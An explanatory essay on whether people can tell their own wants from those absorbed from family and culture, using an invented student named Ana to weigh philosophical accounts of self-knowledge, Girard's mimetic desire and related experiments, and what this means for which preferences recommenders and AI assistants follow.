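# Can people tell what they want apart from what others want, and whose preferences should AI systems follow?

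## What the question asks

People learn what to want partly from parents, friends and strangers on a screen, who show them what exists and what wins approval. Philosophers, economists and psychologists disagree about whether anyone can separate that influence from what they want for themselves. Companies that make recommenders and AI assistants now face the same problem in practice. A recommender chooses which posts, videos, songs or products a user sees. An AI assistant uses a language model to converse with a user, answer questions, give advice and act on the user's behalf. Companies build both to give people what they want, so they have to decide what counts as wanting something and whose wants to follow when people disagree.

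Ana, an invented example, is in her last year of school, and her parents and one of her grandfathers are doctors. She tells an AI assistant that she wants to study medicine and asks it to help her apply. A friend of the family might wonder whether medicine is Ana's idea at all.

Families like hers are common enough in medicine to show up in national statistics. In *Socioeconomic diversity of doctors in the United Kingdom*, Cheetham, Cantle and colleagues (2025) pooled ten years of a government survey covering 358,934 people. They compared each person's current job with the job the household's main earner had when that person was fourteen. After adjusting for age group, sex, country of birth and ethnic group, they found that people from a doctor's household had a 10.1% predicted probability of working as a doctor, fifteen times that of everyone else. The Austrian study *Unto the third generation*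 cites surveys from several countries in which 13 to 25% of medical students had a medically qualified parent, while doctors make up about 0.3% of the population in the US and the UK.

These figures don't separate what children want from the opportunities they have. A doctor's child may also have a better school, money for tuition and a relative who can arrange a week on a hospital ward. Cheetham and colleagues cite admissions data in which less privileged students were less likely to apply to medical school. That may be because fewer of them want to be doctors, though some may hold back because they expect to fail. About nine in ten children of doctors end up in other work.

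### Four questions inside one

Asking whether Ana wants a career in medicine "independently of others" can mean asking whether the want arose without other people. It did not, and the same is true for almost anyone who wants something that a culture had to invent first. Unlike thirst, the wish to become a cardiologist has to be learned from other people.

Her parents could have produced the want in two ways, however. They may have changed what Ana believes, for instance by telling her that doctors rarely lack work, or they may have changed what she cares about underneath. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats these as separate models of preference change. In the belief model, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed, how much a person values each way the world might be stays fixed, and only the probabilities they assign change. Someone who stops believing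 that fluoride prevents cavities may stop preferring fluoride toothpaste, even though they care as much as before about avoiding cavities. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, plus changes in prices and information, could explain even addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing. If they were right, Ana's parents mostly changed her beliefs. The encyclopedia entry is more doubtful, because belief models work only under fairly strong constraints.

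Ana might grant that her parents influenced what she wants and still claim to know which part of the want came from them. That is a claim about self-knowledge. Katja Grace (2016), in *How do we know our own desires?*, describes longing for something without knowing what, then running through the candidates (water? company?) to see which one appeals. So a person can feel a want without knowing its object. Knowing its source is a further step, and harder to check. A person who suspects thirst can drink some water and see whether the longing goes away, but Ana can't grow up again in a family of electricians to see whether she would still want the same thing.

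Another test, which doesn't depend on the past, is whether Ana would still want to study medicine if her parents, teachers and friends stopped caring what she studied. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society*, uses a similar counterfactual to find preferences that are conditional on what other people do or expect. She imagines asking a habitually truthful man whether he would still tell the truth in a world where people systematically lied. He may find that he would not, and he has probably never thought about it before. Bicchieri contrasts this with brushing her teeth, which she does whether or not she expects others to do the same.

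To apply the test, Ana has to make a prediction about a situation she has never been in, and she could get it wrong. The situation also has to be one in which people stop caring now, because imagining that they had never cared would bring back the question of origin.

Other people may also be part of what Ana wants. If she wants the prestige doctors have, which consists of other people's esteem, or a place in the family conversation about patients, we can't describe what she wants without mentioning others. Barrett, in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, separates the object of a desire from its target, the person for whose sake one has it. A parent can want a child to win an award for the child's sake or for the parent's own. Similarly, Ana could want the same medical degree for her own sake or for her mother's.

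The answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others. Suppose Ana picked up her interest from her mother, remembers the week at the clinic when it happened, and would keep reading anatomy books even if her whole family lost interest. She knows her want came from others, but it no longer depends on them, and what she wants is the work itself. Now suppose that her interest would fade within a month of her parents losing theirs, and that she has no idea of this. The interest would have the same history, and she would describe what she wants in the same words.

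The case is different if Ana wants medicine for its prestige. If people stopped admiring doctors, she might drop medicine and, still wanting prestige, look for whatever they admired instead. She gives the assistant the same sentence in all of these cases.

### Wants, preferences and what they would tell the assistant

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses the example of Nora, who desires tea. Nora tends to make herself a cup, finds the lack of it unpleasant, keeps thinking about tea and judges it a good idea. Philosophers dispute which of these tendencies makes her state a desire. According to the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Rival theories define desire in terms of pleasure, the appearance of goodness, attention or a form of learning. This report defines a *want*, or desire,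 loosely enough to fit all these theories, as a state that inclines a person towards something, whether or not they compare it with anything else. The assistant can tell from Ana's message that she has a want, but can tell little about what it competes with.

A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option above another. Ana can want to study medicine and also want to study music without contradiction, but she cannot prefer medicine to music and music to medicine at the same time. She may also not have ranked them yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in a ranking that a person could close in only one way, those she could close in several ways, and those she cannot close because she has no common scale for the options. If Ana could still come to prefer either subject, whoever helps her decide will also help determine which one she prefers.

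Her *stated preference* is what she says she wants when someone asks, or what she tells a system to do. It gives the assistant a task that still needs interpreting. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, separates a user's immediate desires from the final goals behind them. Ana's immediate desire might be a better personal statement, and her final goal a place at medical school, or a working life as a doctor. The assistant's designers also have to choose whether to treat her words as a report from someone with privileged access to her own mind or as one more piece of behaviour. Ashton and Franklin (2022) warn in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that people may report their preferences inaccurately and that the wording of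 a question can sway the answer.

A *revealed preference* is what an observer infers that a person wants from their choices, such as clicks or purchases. By the simplest rule in economics, if a person chose X when Y was also available, X is at least as good as Y for them. Ana's history might show that she puts off chemistry practice and spends her evenings asking about jazz harmony, but that may not mean she prefers music. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that many different sets of goals would make the same behaviour optimal, and that choices carry reliable information only about situations people actually encounter. Ana has never been on a hospital ward at four in the morning, so her past choices can't reliably show what she would want there.

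Manners also distort what choices reveal about preferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a polite guest named Erna declines an apple because it is the last piece of fruit in her host's basket, but she would have taken it if there had also been an orange. A system that inferred her preferences from both choices would reach contradictory conclusions about whether she prefers an apple to nothing.

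Her *reflected preference* is what she would want after thinking it over with good information. Gabriel discusses a similar idea, the preferences a person would have "if I were rational and informed". For Ana it might be the choice she would make after a month of shadowing junior doctors and a frank talk about debt and night shifts. Nobody can observe this preference, so the assistant would have to predict it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no easy way to do that from a person's present preferences and circumstances. Askell and colleagues use the idea anyway when they say that Claude should accept forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". They also caution against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants.

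A reflected preference differs from a meta-preference, which is Ashton and Franklin's term for a preference about one's own preferences. If Ana enjoys jazz more than biochemistry and wishes she didn't, that wish is a meta-preference. She already has it, so the assistant can ask her about it.

*Social consensus* is what most members of a group want or approve of, or have agreed on by some procedure. The assistant would learn little about Ana herself from it, and the answer would depend heavily on which group it chose. Her family may all favor medicine, while most adults in her country think students should choose their own careers.

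Adding up people's preferences is also different from reaching an agreement. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) recommends moving away from aggregate preferences towards a contractualist approach, which roughly means looking for terms on which people could agree to live together. Agreement matters most when a request affects someone else. If Ana asked the assistant to invent volunteer work for her personal statement, that would put other applicants at a disadvantage. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues that there must be limits on what users can get AI systems to do to other people.

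### How recommenders and assistants learn from people

A recommender learns mostly from behaviour. It records what Ana clicks, watches and skips, uses those records to predict what she will choose next, and ranks the available items by that prediction. It then updates its predictions based on how she responds to what it showed her. Because of this loop, a rise in accuracy is hard to interpret, as Ashton and Franklin observe. The recommender may have become better at predicting Ana's existing tastes, her tastes may have changed for unrelated reasons, or its suggestions may have trained her into habits that make her easier to predict.

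An assistant begins as a language model trained to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of writing. Developers then usually collect human ratings, as *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) describes. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training adjusts the assistant to score well on that prediction. The ratings don't record why people prefer an answer or how strongly, and raters cannot indicate whether they chose for themselves or for the public good. Developers also train on written principles. Anthropic uses Claude's constitution in this way, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a comparable document, which includes default behaviour for when a user has stated no preference.

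### Four views and three candidates

There are four competing views on whether Ana can know what she wants apart from what her family wants. The most familiar is that people know their own wants, and Ana's word should normally settle the matter. The French thinker René Girard held that people want things because others want them, which he called mimetic desire. On his view, Ana's want would be a copy of someone else's. Other researchers hold that people often form a preference only when they are asked or have to choose, so Ana may have had no preference to report before the subject came up. The fourth view comes from some philosophers of autonomy, which means governing one's life by one's own wants and values. They hold that medicine can be Ana's own choice wherever the want came from, as long as she now relates to that want in the right way.

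There are also three candidates for what an assistant or a recommender should follow. It could follow Ana's stated preferences (what she says she wants), with her revealed preferences (what her behaviour suggests she wants) as a supplement or a rival. It could follow her reflected preferences, and help her towards what she would want if she had thought it through. Or it could follow social consensus, and give weight to what most people approve of, or have agreed on, for someone in her position.

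## The view that people know their own wants

If Ana says she wants to study medicine, most people would believe her, but they would be slower to believe her if she said her brother wants to study law. Philosophers use the term "first-person authority" for the special standing of what people say about their own minds. Those who defend it have to explain where it comes from and how far it extends.

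*Knowing What I Want* (Byrne, 2011) distinguishes two kinds of access that people may have to their own wants. They have *privileged access* if their beliefs about their own wants are more likely to amount to knowledge than their beliefs about other people's wants. They have *peculiar access* if they can find out what they want in a way that nobody else can use. In Byrne's example, Jim, an office worker, believes that he wants a cup of tea and that his colleague Pam wants coffee. He relies on evidence about Pam, who usually has coffee at this hour and is heading for the kitchen. He is wrong, because she has already had her coffee and wants a chocolate biscuit. Jim doesn't need such evidence to know that he wants tea. Byrne thinks others believe Jim about the tea much more because he will drink a cup if one is available, and look satisfied, than because they are polite.

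Byrne thinks infallibility "sets the bar too high". He also grants that nobody would find it odd to question whether Jim really wants to run the company, or to stay single forever. Ana's wish to be a doctor is more like these ambitions than like the wish for a cup of tea, and it will take years for her behaviour to confirm it.

### Looking at the thing wanted

If someone asks Ana whether she believes it rained last week, she will think about last week's weather, not about herself. Richard Moran calls this transparency and bases his account of authority on it. In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, Moran (2004) distinguishes two kinds of question people can ask about their own minds. A theoretical question, such as "What is it that I feel about him?", requires a person to look for a state that already exists. A deliberative question, such as what to think about the chances of arriving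 on time, requires them to make up their mind. Someone who answers a deliberative question by weighing reasons needs no evidence about themselves, because the answer settles what they think. Their word carries authority because nobody else can settle it for them.

This works only if the reasons settle what the person wants. In *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear* (2004), Moran describes the capacity as "partial, fragile, and imperfect". If Ana can list excellent reasons for studying medicine but they don't affect her inclinations, she can't learn what she wants from the list. She could still find out as a friend might, by noticing how she spends her evenings, but she would then be observing her own want from the outside.

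Desires go against a person's reasons much more often than beliefs do, and Webber (2016) uses this to object to Moran in *Knowing One's Own Desires*. Moran sets bodily desires aside and applies his account to desires that respond to judgment. For example, a desire to change jobs should fade if the person's reasons for moving turn out to be false. Webber answers that people can decide it would be good to cycle to work and still want to drive. Moran himself concedes that someone can be attracted to an activity because it is disgusting. So to settle whether they desire something, people have to ask whether it attracts them, whatever its merits. Webber argues that they must answer this by comparing it with what they already want, so they need some other way of knowing their existing desires. He finds one in Jean-Paul Sartre, who held that desires affect how the world appears to a person. People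 can then learn what they desire by shifting their attention from the world to how it appears to them.

Byrne thinks people can know what they want by looking outward, at their options. He proposes that they typically follow a rule: if doing something is a desirable option, believe that you want to do it. He chooses "desirable" because it handles two cases that "the best" gets wrong. Someone who slightly prefers the Indian restaurant across the street may also want to go to the sushi bar, and know it. A poet may judge that his best option is dinner with a tedious companion, who would otherwise refuse to publish his poetry, and still know that he doesn't want to go.

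The revised rule can still mislead. Byrne imagines lying miserably on a sofa, aware that a bike ride by the river would be delightful but not wanting to go. He doesn't wrongly conclude that he wants to go, because he sees that he intends to stay and that staying has nothing to recommend it. Byrne claims only that the rule usually gives true beliefs, since people tend to want what they think desirable.

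Byrne and Webber disagree about whether a person can judge something desirable without first consulting their own wants. Byrne describes a philosopher deciding whether to join a discussion in the department lounge. The philosopher wonders whether his remarks will win applause or embarrass him, but not whether he wants to join. That is a fair description of how people deliberate, though Webber could answer that applause counts in favor of joining only for someone who would welcome it.

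Byrne's rule could mislead Ana. After hearing at dinner for seventeen years that medicine is a fine life, she probably believes that it is desirable, and by the rule she will conclude that she wants it. She is right if her wants have followed her beliefs. If they haven't, she is in the same position as the man on the sofa, except that he can tell something is missing because he isn't moving. Ana has no such sign, because she is already filling in the forms.

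### Being drawn to it

Eric Marcus thinks neither account captures what it is like to want something. *Knowing what you Want* is about desires that involve the prospect of pleasure, and he counts the desires people consult when choosing a career or a partner among them. He gives three versions of one example. In the first, Issa is hungry but doesn't know what for, and her roommate Rudy tells her it must be ice cream, because she is always happy when she eats it and always regrets eating anything else. In the second, she is listless and goes to the freezer because ice cream has helped before. In the third, she wakes in the night craving ice cream, tosses and turns for a while, and marches to the kitchen.

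Rudy may well be right, and Issa may know from his evidence that she wants ice cream. But Marcus says she is then following Rudy's advice about what will please her, and the thought of ice cream itself does not move her. She knows the want from the inside only in the third version. Marcus makes the same objection to Byrne's rule. Someone who reasons that ice cream tastes good and concludes that she must want some has drawn an inference about herself, and such an inference is not a craving.

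On Marcus's own account, wanting to do something is taking pleasure in imagining it. Issa knows that she wants ice cream because she is imagining it with pleasure, and that is what sends her to the freezer. But people can enjoy imagining a thing and then not enjoy the thing itself, even when they pictured it accurately, because they misjudged how they would respond. Marcus considers someone who longs for an affair with a film star, has one and is miserable. He argues that "I thought I wanted it but I didn't" describes this more accurately than "I wanted it and it was a mistake". On his account, people know what they want when the thing they pursue brings the pleasure they expected.

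Mistakes about what one wants are ordinary. If Ana sincerely denied believing something that she did believe, her friends would need to explain it by something like repression. They would need no such explanation if she found out in her second year that medicine was not what she wanted. Marcus mentions a person better suited to poetry than philosophy, and says that such mistakes often come from lack of exposure, which leaves people with little to go on when they imagine what something would be like. He concludes that "we are often enigmas even to ourselves".

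The test is strict about what counts as a want. Ana's existing inclination towards medicine explains why she is applying, however the course turns out. Marcus accepts that people also call this inclination wanting, but he treats that sense of the word as secondary. A miserable second year would not prove that she never wanted medicine, because he allows that she might have wanted it at eighteen and stopped by twenty. His account also doesn't cover some wants. A father who uses a ruler to divide the bacon equally between his children wants to be fair, and he knows this because he knows what he has judged to be right. If Ana wants to be a doctor because she thinks she ought to relieve suffering, her enjoyment is irrelevant, and Moran's account suits her better.

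### Arguing people out of their wants

In practice, people doubt that others know their own wants for less philosophical reasons. *You are not too "irrational" to know your preferences*, a 2024 forum essay on GreaterWrong by a therapist who writes as DaystarEld, defends the people who are doubted. It draws on thirteen years of practice, five of them with clients from the rationalist and effective altruist communities, whose members highly value clear reasoning. In its main example, Ash sees an ice cream shop and wants to stop. Bryce objects that people merely evolved to enjoy sugar and dairy, and that the money would do more good if spent on malaria nets. When Ash still wants ice cream, Bryce calls it stupid. DaystarEld worries that readers who would dismiss the word "stupid" might give in if their preference were called "irrational".

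DaystarEld defends this view by arguing that wants are feelings, and that reason applies only when a person decides what to do about them. For example, it isn't irrational for someone to want their partner to wash the dishes sometimes, even if the partner earns five times as much. But if the same person insists that a partner who won't wash up can't love them, they have added a belief, which may be false. Anyone who calls another person's conduct irrational should first show that they understand that person's goals, and then that they know something the person doesn't. People also don't have to explain a want to have it. DaystarEld calls "Because I don't want to" a sufficient reason for refusing something, but grants that others may react badly and that their wants count too.

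Several commenters thought the line between wants and beliefs was too sharp. One pointed out that tastes change. Someone may come to enjoy an ice cream flavor they disliked at first, either after a few tries or because it has become high-status among their friends. People may also come to like an activity after spending time with others who do it. DaystarEld agreed completely and added a note saying that preferences keep changing through experience. The claim was that a person who is enjoying the taste of pizza cannot simply decide, in that moment, not to enjoy it. Another commenter argued that many wants contain predictions, and that a smoker's urge for a cigarette includes the thought that smoking it will be good, which the smoker's other beliefs contradict. Someone else replied that this prediction is often correct, but over a shorter period than the prediction that the smoker will regret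 it.

DaystarEld's answer about tastes is reasonable, but it narrows the essay's claim. If a flavor has come to taste better to Ash because Ash's friends admire it, then Ash really does like it, and Bryce would be wrong to say otherwise. But Ash may not know that the friends influenced this. In a footnote, DaystarEld also concedes that "some things we say we want are only things we think we should want". A young person from a family of doctors could easily say they want to practice medicine when they only think they should, and the feeling Ash consults about ice cream may be fainter about a forty-year career. DaystarEld relies on clinical experience and gives no figures for how often people make this mistake.

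### Mill's comparison

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that nobody may tell an adult not to do what they choose with their life for their own benefit. His reasons, given in the chapter *Of the Limits to the Authority of Society over the Individual*, need no theory of introspection. People care more about their own well-being than almost anyone else does, and even the most ordinary person has far better means of knowing their "own feelings and circumstances" than others have. When society overrules someone, it has to rely on general presumptions that may not fit the case.

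On Mill's argument, Ana could be wrong about her wants fairly often and still be right more often than whoever overruled her. She knows which lessons bore her and how she felt during the week at the clinic, while an assistant knows only what she types. Mill can also allow that Ana is mistaken today about something she is well placed to discover, because she may have the means of knowledge without having used them. He wanted people to encourage one another towards wiser aims, but objected to their taking over the decision.

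The comparison is less one-sided when the other party is a parent. Mill made an exception for "cases of strong personal attachment" when he claimed that others have little interest in a person's welfare. Ana's mother also knows far more than Ana about what a hospital ward is like at four in the morning. Predicting whether Ana would enjoy the work takes both her mother's knowledge of the job and Ana's better knowledge of her own feelings.

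Mill didn't think that people's wants were reliably their own, either. Earlier in the book, he complained that people who follow custom have no contrary inclination to suppress, because it doesn't occur to them to want anything else. Ana could therefore be the best judge of what she wants even if all her wants came from her family.

### Longing for something unknown

Katja Grace felt a longing but couldn't tell what it was for. Her case is harder for the view to explain, because she was the person best placed to know. She regards her way of finding out as educated guessing, and she wonders whether she is also guessing, only more insightfully, when she seems to know at once. If so, people might be wrong about their desires fairly often.

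The philosopher Krista Lawlor holds something close to this, and Marcus discusses her example of Katherine, who is unsure whether she wants another child. Katherine lingers over the memory of holding a newborn while she puts away her son's outgrown clothes, and feels what may be envy when an acquaintance announces a pregnancy. When she tries saying "I want another child", she feels a sense of ease. Marcus accepts that people find out what they want this way. But he compares the process to a ladder that they can put aside once they feel the desire itself, and he denies that they keep inferring the desires they act on every day.

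Grace's method fits his account fairly well. She accepts a guess only if it feels right, and nobody else can check that for her. Her case is evidence against the idea that people always know what they want, but much weaker evidence that someone else would know better.

Grace also notes that we usually believe people who say they want something delicious, though they may be wrong about which of two cookies is the delicious one. The same is probably true of careers. Ana is more likely to be right that she wants work with people, or work that her family respects, than that she wants medicine, because the claim about medicine depends on facts about it that she hasn't learned yet.

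None of these ways of finding out what one wants requires knowing what caused the want. Ana can weigh the reasons for a medical career, ask whether it is desirable, or picture herself on a ward and see whether the picture attracts her. In each case she attends to medicine, and at most to how she feels about it now. She can therefore know that she wants to be a doctor without knowing why, just as Issa can know that she is craving ice cream without remembering the advertisement that set it off. For the same reason, these methods give Ana no special authority about the cause. If she says that her parents had nothing to do with it, she is offering a theory about her past, and her brother, who grew up with her, may have a better one.

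## The view that desires are copied from others

René Girard argued that people want what others seem to want, mostly without knowing it. He left France for the United States in 1947, taught French and comparative literature there, and drew his theory from novels. In *Deceit, Desire, and the Novel* (1961), he used the work of Cervantes, Stendhal, Flaubert, Dostoevsky and Proust as evidence. A 2018 essay in The New York Review of Books translates the book's French title as "Romantic falsehood and novelistic truth". The falsehood is the belief that a person's desires come from an inner self that other people haven't shaped.

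### Subject, model and object

Girard described desire as a triangle, where people usually picture a straight line from a person to the thing they want. In the triangle, a subject wants an object after picking up the desire for it from a model, whom Girard also called a "mediator." *Desire Violence and Religion*, a sympathetic account in Inference, applies this to why a man loves a woman. Girard's explanation is that someone else loves her, while two older ones are that she is lovable and that he imagines she is.

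The theory doesn't apply to bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, which Girard called appetites and accepted that people feel without a model to copy. According to the theory, a thirsty person needs a drink regardless of what others want, but she wants champagne because of other people. In *An appeal for the consideration of the Mimetic Theory of René Girard*, a philosophy thesis that defends the theory, Stewart (2013) gives prestige, honour and territory as typical objects of the fiercest rivalries and calls them inventions of human culture. A medical career also counts as an object of desire rather than appetite, even if the salary pays for food.

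Girard thought that, underneath, subjects want to be like the model, and he called this metaphysical desire. *Inference* traces it to childhood, when everyone is surrounded by adults who seem to lack nothing. Bi, in *Interpreting Girard Lecture II Transcript*, contrasts it with wanting an experience. People can buy a car for its mileage or for the image it gives them, and they probably care about both. Bi also describes friends who longed to be entrepreneurs before they had done any of the work. On this account, Ana wants to be the sort of person her mother seems to be at dinner, and a medical degree looks like the way to become one.

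### Distant models and near ones

Girard's example of someone with a distant model is Don Quixote, an ageing country gentleman who has read too many romances and wants to be a knight-errant. His model is Amadis of Gaul, the hero of one of those romances. In one episode, Don Quixote goes into the mountains to do penance for love because Amadis did so when his lady rejected him. Don Quixote's own lady, Dulcinea, has not rejected him, and he explains to his squire that the point is to go mad without a reason. He has copied even his despair from Amadis, and he says so openly. He can never quarrel with Amadis over a castle or a lady, because they don't live in the same world.

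A near model shares the subject's world, which gives the subject a motive to hide the copying, since admitting it would mean that a rival had taught them what to want. In Proust's novel, for example, Mme Verdurin loathes the aristocratic Guermantes family until she marries into it. Stewart adds that Western thought since about Descartes has prized desires that are unique to the individual, so people readily see imitation in others but find it unpleasant to see in themselves.

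The other change is that the model becomes an obstacle. Suppose Ana wants a place at a particular medical school because a classmate wants one. If the school has only one place left, the classmate is now competing with her for it. Ana's interest may also make the classmate want the place more, which makes Ana want it more in turn. Girard believed that this loop tends to continue until the rivals care more about each other than about the object. Ana's mother is a distant model in this sense, even though they live in the same house, because she already has her degree and isn't competing for the place.

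The literary scholar Joshua Landy, in *Deceit, Desire, and the Literature Professor* (2012), objects that copying does not lead to conflict unless what both people want is scarce. If one man beside a lake decides to swim and another copies him, they don't fight, because the lake has room for both. Someone who envies a friend's phone usually asks where to buy one. Conflict also doesn't require copying, since people who are short of food will fight over it without copying anyone. Landy prefers Thomas Hobbes's explanation, that two people become enemies when they want the same thing and can't both have it. This explanation fits Ana and her classmate just as well, however each of them came to want the place.

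Some of Girard's readers have applied the theory to technology. The essay in The New York Review of Books argues that social media turns everyone into everyone else's near model, so that friends answer one another's holiday photographs with better ones. It also notes that Peter Thiel, who studied with Girard at Stanford, was Facebook's first outside investor. By the same reasoning, a recommender that shows people what others are watching gives them models to copy. *Computational scapegoats* (2025) applies Girard to language models, which learn by copying human writing. It argues that people want to build AI partly out of a sense of lack, which would be hard to reproduce in a machine that copied them. Both are interpretations, and neither measures whether anyone's desires changed.

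### What it means if a want feels spontaneous

If people usually copy wants without knowing it, a copied want feels the same as any other. Ana's sense that medicine was her own idea would then be no evidence either way. This argument depends only on Girard's claim that the copying is hidden, so it could hold even if people copied just some of their wants.

If Ana enjoys picturing herself on a ward, by Marcus's account she wants to be there, but Girard could say that she is really enjoying picturing herself as her mother. Girardians also expect people to feel disappointed when they get what they wanted, because getting it doesn't turn them into the person whose desire they copied. Bi is more hopeful and thinks people can come to want an activity for its own sake once they have enough experience of it. If so, Ana might learn from a few months on the wards what she wants from then on, which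 she can't learn from her current feelings about medicine, but she still wouldn't learn where the desire began.

### Watching someone reach for a sweet

The experiment closest to Girard's claim is in *Your goal is mine* (Lebreton, Kawa and colleagues, 2012). The researchers showed participants short videos of sweets, toys, clothes, tools and other ordinary objects. The objects came in pairs that differed only in color, and somebody reached for one object in each pair but not the other. The videos never showed the person's face, and the researchers swapped which color was reached for between participants. Some of the comparison videos included a person who left the object alone, or an object that moved by itself, so the presence of a person or of movement alone could not explain the result.

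Participants in one study (116 people, according to Scientific American's *You want that?*) rated an object as more desirable when they had seen someone else go for it. Brain scans suggested that this happens because areas that respond to other people's actions influence areas that track how much a person values something. The effect was larger in people whose scans showed a stronger connection between these areas.

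Later studies repeated the result, but the effects were small. Forgeot d’Arc, Vinckier and colleagues (2016), in *Mimetic desire in autism spectrum disorder*, tested 20 autistic adults and 19 others, using the 60 pairs of objects that had produced the largest effects in the original study. Ratings rose by about 0.08 of a standard deviation in both groups. The effect varied so much between people that many of them probably rated the untouched objects higher. Forgeot d’Arc and colleagues give the original study's average effect as 0.18, without stating the unit.

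Ticini, Urgesi and Kotz (2017), in *Modulating Mimetic Preference with Theta Burst Stimulation of the Inferior Parietal Cortex*, found a rise in ratings of about half a point on a ten-point scale among twelve volunteers. They expected the effect to shrink when they used magnetic pulses to disrupt a brain area that responds to other people's actions. Instead, it grew for tools and didn't change for other objects, so the proposed mechanism is still uncertain.

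*Grasp and remember* (Kafkas, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) compared a human hand with a robotic one. The 74 students rated objects that a hand had grasped at 48 out of 100 on average, and untouched objects at 45.7. The human hand did not raise ratings significantly more than the robotic one, though a study of this size could easily miss a difference. Few people would think a robotic hand wants the object it grasps. If the two hands have the same effect, these experiments may show only that people like an object slightly more after watching something happen to it, not that they copy desires.

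The students also liked the untouched objects nearly as much, so most of their liking didn't come from seeing the hand. A Girardian could say that they had copied a taste for apples from their families years before, but the experiment didn't test that. Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues and Kafkas and colleagues didn't ask participants why they liked an object, so their studies can't show whether people noticed the influence. Inserm's *Decision-making, a contagious process*, a press release about a different experiment, reports that people who watched others make prudent, patient or lazy choices began to make similar choices "without their even noticing it".

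Girardians often cite children's behavior as evidence. Girard wrote that if you put some children in a room with an identical toy for each of them, they will quarrel over the toys. Stewart presents this as an experimental result but gives no figures, and the laboratory papers use it only as an illustration. Bi mentions the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff's observation that babies less than an hour old copy facial expressions. Developmental psychologists have since disputed whether newborns imitate at all. Even if they do, copying a movement is different from copying a desire, which is what Girard's theory is about.

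Imitating someone's choice can also be a sensible way to learn. Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues describe mimetic desire as a way for people to share information about what is good or bad without having to try everything. If Ana wants to be a doctor because her mother's contentment showed her that it is a satisfying life, her beliefs may have changed while what she cares about stayed the same. In Girard's theory, the job attracts Ana because her mother wants it. Ana would follow her mother on either account, but if she learned that her mother had been unhappy all along and still longed for the job, her interest should fade on the information account and not on Girard's.

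### Landy's case against Girard

Landy argues that Girard picked examples that fit and altered ones that didn't. Girard claimed that a vain character desires whatever someone they admire already desires, and that all Proust's characters are vain in this way. But in Proust's novel, Robert de Saint-Loup, who greatly admires the narrator, sees a photograph of the woman the narrator loves and can't believe how ordinary she looks.

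The evidence from Dostoevsky's novella *The Eternal Husband* is more mixed. Girard said that the husband, Pavel Pavlovitch, can desire only through Veltchaninov, his wife's lover. Landy replies that Pavel had been married for ten years before the lover appeared, so the lover can't have caused Pavel's love for his wife. That is a good objection about the first marriage, but Girard's reading does better later in the story, when the widowed Pavel insists on taking Veltchaninov to meet the girl he now hopes to marry. This is hard to explain unless Pavel wants his old rival's approval. So Pavel seems to have fallen in love once without a model and once with one, which doesn't fit easily with Girard's claim that desire always needs a model.

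Girard's use of myths raises a more serious problem. He held that human communities began with the collective murder of an innocent victim, and that myths disguise this murder. The myth of Oedipus doesn't present him as an innocent victim, but Girard wrote that "far from disproving my theory, this silence confirms it". Landy objects that he could prove the story is about chickens in the same way, since Girard's reasoning counts missing evidence as confirmation.

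Bi accepts that the theory doesn't rest mainly on experiments, and says its proof is the range of things it explains. Inference argues that we should expect such a range from a hypothesis about how human culture began. But a theory gets credit for explaining many cases only if some of them could have gone against it. Landy points out that Girardians can always find a model, because everyone is surrounded by people who want different things. He has one brother on the left and another on the right, so whichever party he joins, he will appear to have copied somebody. To explain his choice, a Girardian would have to say why he followed that brother, and if the answer is another model, why he followed that one.

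The same problem arises for doctors' children, most of whom don't become doctors. It also arises for Don Quixote's priest and barber, who know *Amadis* well enough to save it from the fire when they burn his library, but don't try to become knights themselves. A Girardian can say that these people followed other models, but could say the same of any result. The theory could be tested if it predicted which model a person would follow, and how strongly. Lebreton and colleagues did something like this by choosing the model themselves, but they tested a much narrower claim than Girard's.

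### Tastes without a model

People seem to want some things that they couldn't have copied from anyone. Landy gives the example of pica, an eating disorder that makes people crave things like paint or candle wax. They are usually too ashamed to talk about it, so they are unlikely to have learned the craving from one another. A young woman in Victorian England could find that she desired women without knowing anyone else who did. People also don't copy every desire they see. Children see their parents happily eat Brussels sprouts, yet spit them out themselves. In the autism study, autistic participants were as open to the effect as anyone else, so Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues suggest that the unusual interests of many autistic people may come from something in the interests themselves.

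Girardians can answer that some of these wants are appetites, which their theory doesn't claim are copied. That is plausible for the sprouts and perhaps for sexual orientation, where they could add that a model only directs the appetite towards a particular person. But if they count every want that lacks a model as an appetite, the claim that all desires have models becomes true by definition. Nobody could then apply it to Ana without first deciding, on other grounds, whether her interest in anatomy is an appetite or a desire.

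Landy also asks who wanted the thing first. If he likes a novelist because his friend does, and the friend likes the novelist because of someone else, the chain has to start with a person who simply liked the books. Inference answers with what Girard called double mediation, in which two people are each anxious to know what the other wants. One misreads a glance, concludes that the other is after a certain object, and rushes to get it first. The other sees him rush and starts to want it too, which the first takes as proof that he was right. Neither wanted the object to begin with, so a chain of copied desires can start with a mistake.

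This answers the regress by showing that a shared desire can begin without an original one. But it also implies that what people come to desire is an accident. That may explain a craze for a particular toy, though it doesn't explain well why people in so many times and places have wanted music, or why someone would invent a thing that nobody had yet wanted.

### How much is copied

In his strongest statements, Girard said that human beings have no desires of their own. A few counterexamples are enough to refute that claim, and Landy provides them. Even the claim that "nearly all" desires are copied, which allows for exceptions such as pica, goes far beyond what the experiments support. Girard didn't always hold the strong view. In a late book of conversations, he said that people in rich countries have "real possibilities of true autonomy", though they commonly waste them. Bi doesn't defend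 the strong view either, and argues that imitation is the strongest influence on what people value but that experience and reason also shape it.

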